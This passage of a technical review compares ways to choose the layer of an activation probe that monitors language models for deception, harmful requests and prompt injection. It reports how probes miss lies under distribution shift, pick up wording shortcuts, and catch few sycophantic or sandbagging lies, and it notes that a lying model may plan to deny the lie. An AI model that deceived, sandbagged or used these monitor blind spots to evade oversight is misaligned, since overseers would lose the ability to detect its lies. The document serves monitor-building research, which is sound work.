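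A monitor can therefore have a better average on new data and still do worse on the few lies or harmful requests it has to catch, as in the example with 20 reversed statements in 1,000.

Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and transfer. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, and that larger datasets don't remove the effect and may strengthen it. Deception data are vulnerable to this, as the labelling problems in Hopkins and colleagues' study showed.

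*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) added three kinds of shortcut to three text-classification datasets and compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across training environments. Ordinary training had the higher held-out accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers inverted the shortcut in the test data, the invariant method was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Because the shortcuts were artificial and the inversion deliberate, the experiment shows how large this reversal in ranking can be, but not how common it is.

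Measuring worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy may not reveal the problem in advance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) used data from several sources in which the share of positive labels varied by source, then changed that relation in the test data. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on held-out data was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift predicted accuracy after the shift much better. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result suggests that dividing the held-out examples into finer groups is not enough, and that the groups need to come from data unlike the training set.

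## Ways to choose a layer for a deception or harm monitor

Most published monitors use a layer chosen by held-out accuracy or convention. The alternatives differ mainly in the labelled data they need, and researchers have tested few of them for choosing a probe's layer.

### The high-stakes and Gemini probes

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probes by five-fold cross-validation on their synthetic training conversations, using an early version of the probe. When they later repeated the comparison, accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly, so keeping layer 31 probably made little difference. The comparison covered only the training distribution, so it doesn't show whether another layer would have worked better on real conversations.

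The researchers used more varied data to choose the pooling method. GPT-4o labelled conversations from six outside sources, and the researchers split four of the sources into development and test sets. Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development sets, above 0.95, so they used it from then on. Another method scored slightly higher on the test sets, which can easily happen when the test data play no part in the choice.

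Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model for all their Gemini probes, and they describe no search over layers. They focused on how deployment would differ from training. They trained mostly on short prompts, then tested on prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, conversations that turn malicious gradually, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The short harmless prompts in the test set were all coding requests, which were absent from the harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

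These are the shares of attacks that two of the probes missed:

| Test data | Linear probe, mean pooling | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It reads the same layer as the linear probe it was compared with, so none of the improvement comes from the choice of layer. The comparison probably makes linear probes look worse than they are, because the training settings suited larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, a linear probe trained with these settings had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression.

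Changing the training data could help just as much. An ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts, but one also trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Choosing the best of 100 random starting points by validation score lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.003, much less than the 0.039 reduction from replacing the linear probe with the best design.

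### Held-out accuracy as a minimum requirement

The Earliest Informative Layer rule picks the earliest layer whose held-out AUROC is high enough. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a similar rule for probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads. Held-out scores were near 1.0 at most layers, so the researchers considered all layers that scored within 0.005 of the best and chose the one closest to the middle of the model.

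These rules can select different layers even on a simple curve. On Bajwa and Poesio's nearly flat deception curve, their rule selected layer 12 of 32. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would have selected layer 11 or earlier, and the prompt-injection rule would have selected layer 16. The held-out scores give no reason to expect any one of the three to transfer best.

A minimum score also doesn't protect against a shortcut that works at every layer. The standard prompt-injection probe had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test. This fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a "clean twin", a matched conversation without the attack, even in applications the probe had seen in training. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data raised the clean-twin score to 0.98. The researchers chose the layer by the same rule for both probes, so the improvement came mainly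 from the data.

A minimum depth prevents the Earliest Informative Layer rule from selecting the token embeddings, which it would otherwise have selected in the robot study. That study excluded the first quarter of the layers, and the same cutoff would still allow the layers that Apollo, McKenzie and colleagues, and Bajwa and Poesio chose.

A words-only classifier is a useful second check. If it does about as well as the probe on held-out data, the builder cannot tell from the held-out scores at which layer the network begins to represent more than wording, and should change the data before comparing layers. McKenzie and colleagues used such a classifier to find and remove training examples whose labels could be guessed from a few telltale words.

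### Leaving out a dataset to choose the layer

A builder can also run a leave-one-dataset-out test at every layer and keep the layer with the best average score across the held-out datasets. The test needs several labelled datasets, but none of them has to come from deployment.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose a layer in a similar way. They collected true and false statements of five kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics), trained a probe on one kind at a time and tested it on the others. Based on the results, they chose layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

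The probes at that layer transferred well between most of the five kinds of statement, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. None of the five kinds involves pressure from a user, so the search could not test for it. In most of the models tested, transfer between sycophantic lies and the other kinds of statement was highest at two depths, one in the middle layers and one in the late layers. A search that included sycophantic lies might have chosen a different layer. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on all of them.

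Leaving out a dataset also can't expose a shortcut that all the datasets share, such as the telltale words that let the robot probe at layer 0 do well even on new tasks.

With only a few datasets, a single one can decide which layer is chosen. In Fomin's results, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B beats layer 19 by an average of 12 points across the four individual datasets compared earlier, but the standard error of that lead is about 15 points. Without BIPIA, the search would choose layer 19. A builder should check the result on each dataset, particularly the worst one, before trusting the average.

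Results from one model may not apply to another. Fomin also trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them inactive. Probes on the original activations did better on left-out datasets in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838, but probes on the autoencoder features did better in Gemma-3-27B, with an accuracy of 76% against 68%. David and colleagues relied on Fomin's finding that late layers of Llama-3.1-8B do well on left-out datasets, but they used the same model and compared the layers again on their own data.

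The scores used to choose a layer overestimate its performance, so at least one dataset has to be kept out of the search. The search may also help little, as it would have for Stacey and colleagues' correctness probes, where choosing by held-out scores already gave a nearly optimal layer.

### A small validation set from the new setting

Labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run are the most relevant data for choosing a layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) recommends setting aside a small number for this purpose. Its own results use the layer with the highest AUROC on test data that combine several kinds of shift. The paper acknowledges that these results show the strongest signal a probe could find, not how well a selection procedure would work.

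In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect of using test data to choose a layer. They fitted logistic regression probes at every stage of six models of electrical brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEG). They used three tasks and both trained and random weights for each model, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they selected a stage once by validation score and once by test score.

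Choosing the stage on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the last one when chosen on test data, but the stage chosen on validation data did worse than the last one. In another 11, an intermediate stage kept its advantage. The largest advantage was 0.202, but the same network with random weights had a similar peak, so it must have come from the architecture rather than from training.

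The two ways of selecting give different results for two reasons. The highest of many noisy test scores tends to be too high, and noisy validation scores sometimes select a stage that really is worse. Jeon and colleagues' average combines both effects, so a builder can't simply subtract it from a published peak as a correction. In one combination, two runs selected different stages because the validation scores were nearly tied. The estimated benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

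That task had 157 validation examples, and the builder of a deception monitor may have fewer. With 16 lies and 16 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08. With 50 of each, the standard error is still about 0.04. Testing every layer on the same examples makes comparisons between layers more precise than these figures suggest, but probably not enough to distinguish layers with nearly equal scores.

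The examples may be more useful for training the probe than for choosing a layer. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding only 32 labelled conversations from the new setting improved their probes, and that synthetic training data still helped when they had 256 such conversations. A builder with a few dozen confirmed lies therefore has to decide how many to use for choosing a layer and how many for training the probe.

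### Penalising features that vary between datasets

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a selection rule that uses labelled data from several sources but none from the new one. It scores each candidate model as

score = validation accuracy − r × variation

To compute the variation, they compare each feature's distribution in every pair of training datasets, using only examples with the same label, then take the largest difference for each feature and average over the features. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They set r, which determines the size of the penalty, to the standard deviation of the candidates' accuracies divided by the standard deviation of their variations, leaving out candidates more than 10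 percentage points below the best.

The penalty can change which probe is chosen in the worked example from the previous section. Suppose that a second labelled dataset also contains truthful answers, but the planned answer is a weaker signal there, averaging ±1 instead of ±2. The late probe is 99.1% accurate on the first dataset and 93.7% on the second, for an average of 96.4%. The early probe is 90% accurate on both, so the late probe still has the higher validation accuracy. But the distribution of the late probe's scores for true statements differs between the two datasets, with a total variation distance of 0.33, while the early probe's distribution does not change. If r is above about 0.2, the rule selects the early probe.

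However, estimating r requires more than two candidates. With only two, r equals the difference in their accuracy divided by the difference in their variation. If the more accurate candidate also varies more, the penalty exactly cancels its accuracy advantage.

Ye and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers from three collections of datasets, choosing among 200 networks each time. Choosing by the rule instead of by validation accuracy alone raised average accuracy on the unseen dataset from 84.9% to 86.6% in the first collection, from 67.1% to 68.1% in the second, and from 75.7% to 76.3% in the third. The rule chose a better network in 9 of 12 tests, the same one in 2 and a worse one in 1. The gains were modest, and the candidates were whole networks rather than layers of a single network.

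The researchers also proved that the loss of performance on new data is limited if features that are stable across the training datasets remain fairly stable elsewhere. This condition fails in their example, where every training image with one label has a red background, every image with the other has a blue one, and new images reverse the colours. Each label's colour is the same in every training dataset, so the penalty has no effect on a classifier that relies on colour. The same would happen to a deception monitor if every lie in its training data followed an instruction to lie.

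### Comparing probe directions

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a truth probe will transfer. For a probe A from one dataset and a probe B trained on the new data, it is

similarity = w_A·(Σw_B) / √[(w_A·(Σw_A)) × (w_B·(Σw_B))]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which describes how much each entry of the activation vector varies and which entries vary together. In the researchers' experiments, this similarity explained 98% of the variance in the AUROC after transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five types of distribution, it explained 95.7% to 99.9%.

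The activations in Σ don't need labels, but training probe B requires labels for the new data. A builder who has those labels can test probe A on that data, so the measure doesn't solve the problem of choosing a layer in advance.

The close relationship is also partly to be expected, because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Probe B separates true from false statements almost perfectly on that data, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must separate them well too.

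A builder could also compare layers without labels from the new setting by training one probe on role-plays and another on sandbagging at each layer, then measuring how closely their scores agree on unlabelled deployment conversations. Strong disagreement would show that at least one probe is unreliable there. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are reliable, because they could have learned the same shortcut. Ying and colleagues did not test this method.

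### Choosing a layer without labels

Some criteria for choosing a layer use only the arrangement of its activations. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these criteria for probes that detect false or unsupported answers. The best one uses a layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its activations vary.

They estimate this number from distances. For each activation, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the chance that this ratio exceeds a value m is

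P(ratio > m) = m^(−d)

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only about 1.035 in 20, because a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away when there are many dimensions. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

In many of the models, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and again near the end, where the peak was often higher. The researchers suggest that the early peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one reflects the wording details that the model needs to predict the next token. Their rule takes the first peak, but skips it if the dimension then keeps rising over the next several layers.

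These are the average AUROCs of small neural-network probes at the selected layers:

| Criterion | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

On questions, choosing the layer at the first peak worked about as well as choosing by validation loss in Llama and slightly better in Mistral. Its advantage was clearer on summaries. But the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the results don't show which method would lead to a better layer after the data distribution shifts.

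This rule does not use labels, so a shortcut in the labels cannot affect it. A builder could compute the intrinsic dimension on unlabelled conversations from deployment. But because it uses no labels, the rule gives the same layer for every property of a given set of texts. If deception and sycophancy are easiest to detect at different depths in the same conversations, it cannot find the best layer for both.

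### Changing what the probe reads

A builder can also change how the probe uses the network instead of looking for a better layer. Sim and Park combined all layers, and Yoo and Skapars kept only directions that a language model judged likely to transfer. *Prompted to Discriminate* changes the activations by asking the model to classify the input.

The method adds a short instruction after the user's message, such as one telling the model to begin its reply by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the last token of this suffix. The system then discards the suffix, so it doesn't affect the reply. The main version of the suffix is only 29 tokens long, and processing it reuses the computation the model has already done for the message.

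The paper trained linear probes with different suffixes and left each dataset out of training in turn. This table gives the average change in AUROC on nine datasets with malicious prompts, in hundredths:

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
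| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model for a malicious-or-benign classification improved results in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. In Llama and Gemma, the labels A and B worked about as well, even though the model wasn't told what they meant, so most of the gain seems to come from asking for a classification at all. Naming the real classes further improved recall at a 1% false positive rate, but this result was noisier.

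A fair test of a classification suffix compares it with a neutral suffix, because moving the probe to a later token can change its performance regardless of the added text's content. Classification suffixes beat a neutral instruction to read carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons. The effect was weak in Qwen, where the probe already did very well without a suffix.

The choice of layer mattered little here. In Gemma, the gain was 0.032 at the main layer and 0.031 at another late layer. Most of the more complex pooling probes also improved.

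The study did not test deception, which could be harder. For a deception monitor, the suffix would be a question, placed after the model's answer, about whether that answer was deceptive. A model that has just lied may plan to deny it, and a probe on a late layer could learn to detect the planned denial instead of the lie. A builder could supply the same answer to that question for every example, as Moustafa and colleagues did, but no study has shown that this improves transfer to new kinds of lie.

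### A selection procedure for a deception monitor

The following procedure combines these methods for monitor builders who have several kinds of staged lies but few real ones. "Tested" means a study compared the step with an alternative. "Inferred" means the step follows from evidence about a different problem, or researchers have used it without comparing it with an alternative.

| Step | Status |
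|---|---|
| 1. Group the examples by kind of lie and reserve at least one kind for the final test. | Tested. Held-out data from familiar sources hide failures that new sources reveal. |
| 2. Compare the probe with a words-only classifier and exclude the first quarter of the layers. | Partly tested. The robot study showed that this avoids the embeddings, but not that it improves transfer. |
| 3. Train on all but one of the remaining kinds, test on the missing one, and repeat at every layer. | Inferred. Ying and colleagues chose a layer in a similar way but did not compare it with one chosen by held-out accuracy. |
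| 4. Compare the layers by their worst result as well as their average, and settle near ties in favour of the middle. | Inferred. The prompt-injection study preferred the middle layer but did not test this preference. |
| 5. Retrain at the chosen layer on all the kinds used in the search, with a few real examples if available. | Partly tested. Real examples improved high-stakes probes, but there is no such test for deception. |
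| 6. Set the threshold on honest answers, including some from situations that tempt the model to lie. | Partly tested. Researchers have set thresholds on ordinary chats, but the tempting situations are an inference. |
| 7. Measure recall once on the reserved kind. | Tested. The EEG study found that choosing a layer on the test data inflates the result. |

Suppose that a model has 40 layers and the builder has four kinds of lie. The builder reserves lies told under harm pressure for the final test and uses the other three to choose a layer. A words-only classifier has an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out data, so wording alone does not explain the probes' scores. All the numbers in this example are invented. The held-out column gives the AUROC on familiar data, and the next three give the AUROC on each kind when it was left out of training:

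| Layer | Held-out | Instructed lies | Role-plays | Sandbagging | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.640 |
| 12 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.767 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.827 |
| 24 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.833 |
| 32 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.803 |

Under the usual workflow, the builder would keep layer 32, which is best on two kinds of lie but poor on sandbagging. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would select layer 4, or layer 12 if the builder excludes the first quarter of the network. Layer 24 has the best average and layer 20 has the best worst-case result, but both margins are too small to mean much with a few hundred examples. The builder treats these two layers as tied and chooses layer 20, the middle of the model.

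After retraining the probe at layer 20 on all three kinds of lie, the builder finds the threshold at which it flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary conversations. The standard error of this false positive rate is about 0.1 percentage points. But at the same threshold, the probe also flags 8% of 1,000 honest answers from situations that tempt the model to lie. The operator expects many such situations, so the builder raises the threshold until the probe flags only 1% of these answers.

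The builder then tests the monitor once on 200 lies told under harm pressure. It catches 56, a recall of 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 34%. The builder also tests it on a separate set of honest answers from the same situations and finds that the false positive rate is still close to the intended 1%. Without this check, the 28% might be the recall at a different false positive rate.

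After this result, the builder might want to try layer 24 on the same 200 lies. If layer 24 catches more of them, it may be the better choice, but the builder has then used those lies as validation data and needs new ones for the final test.
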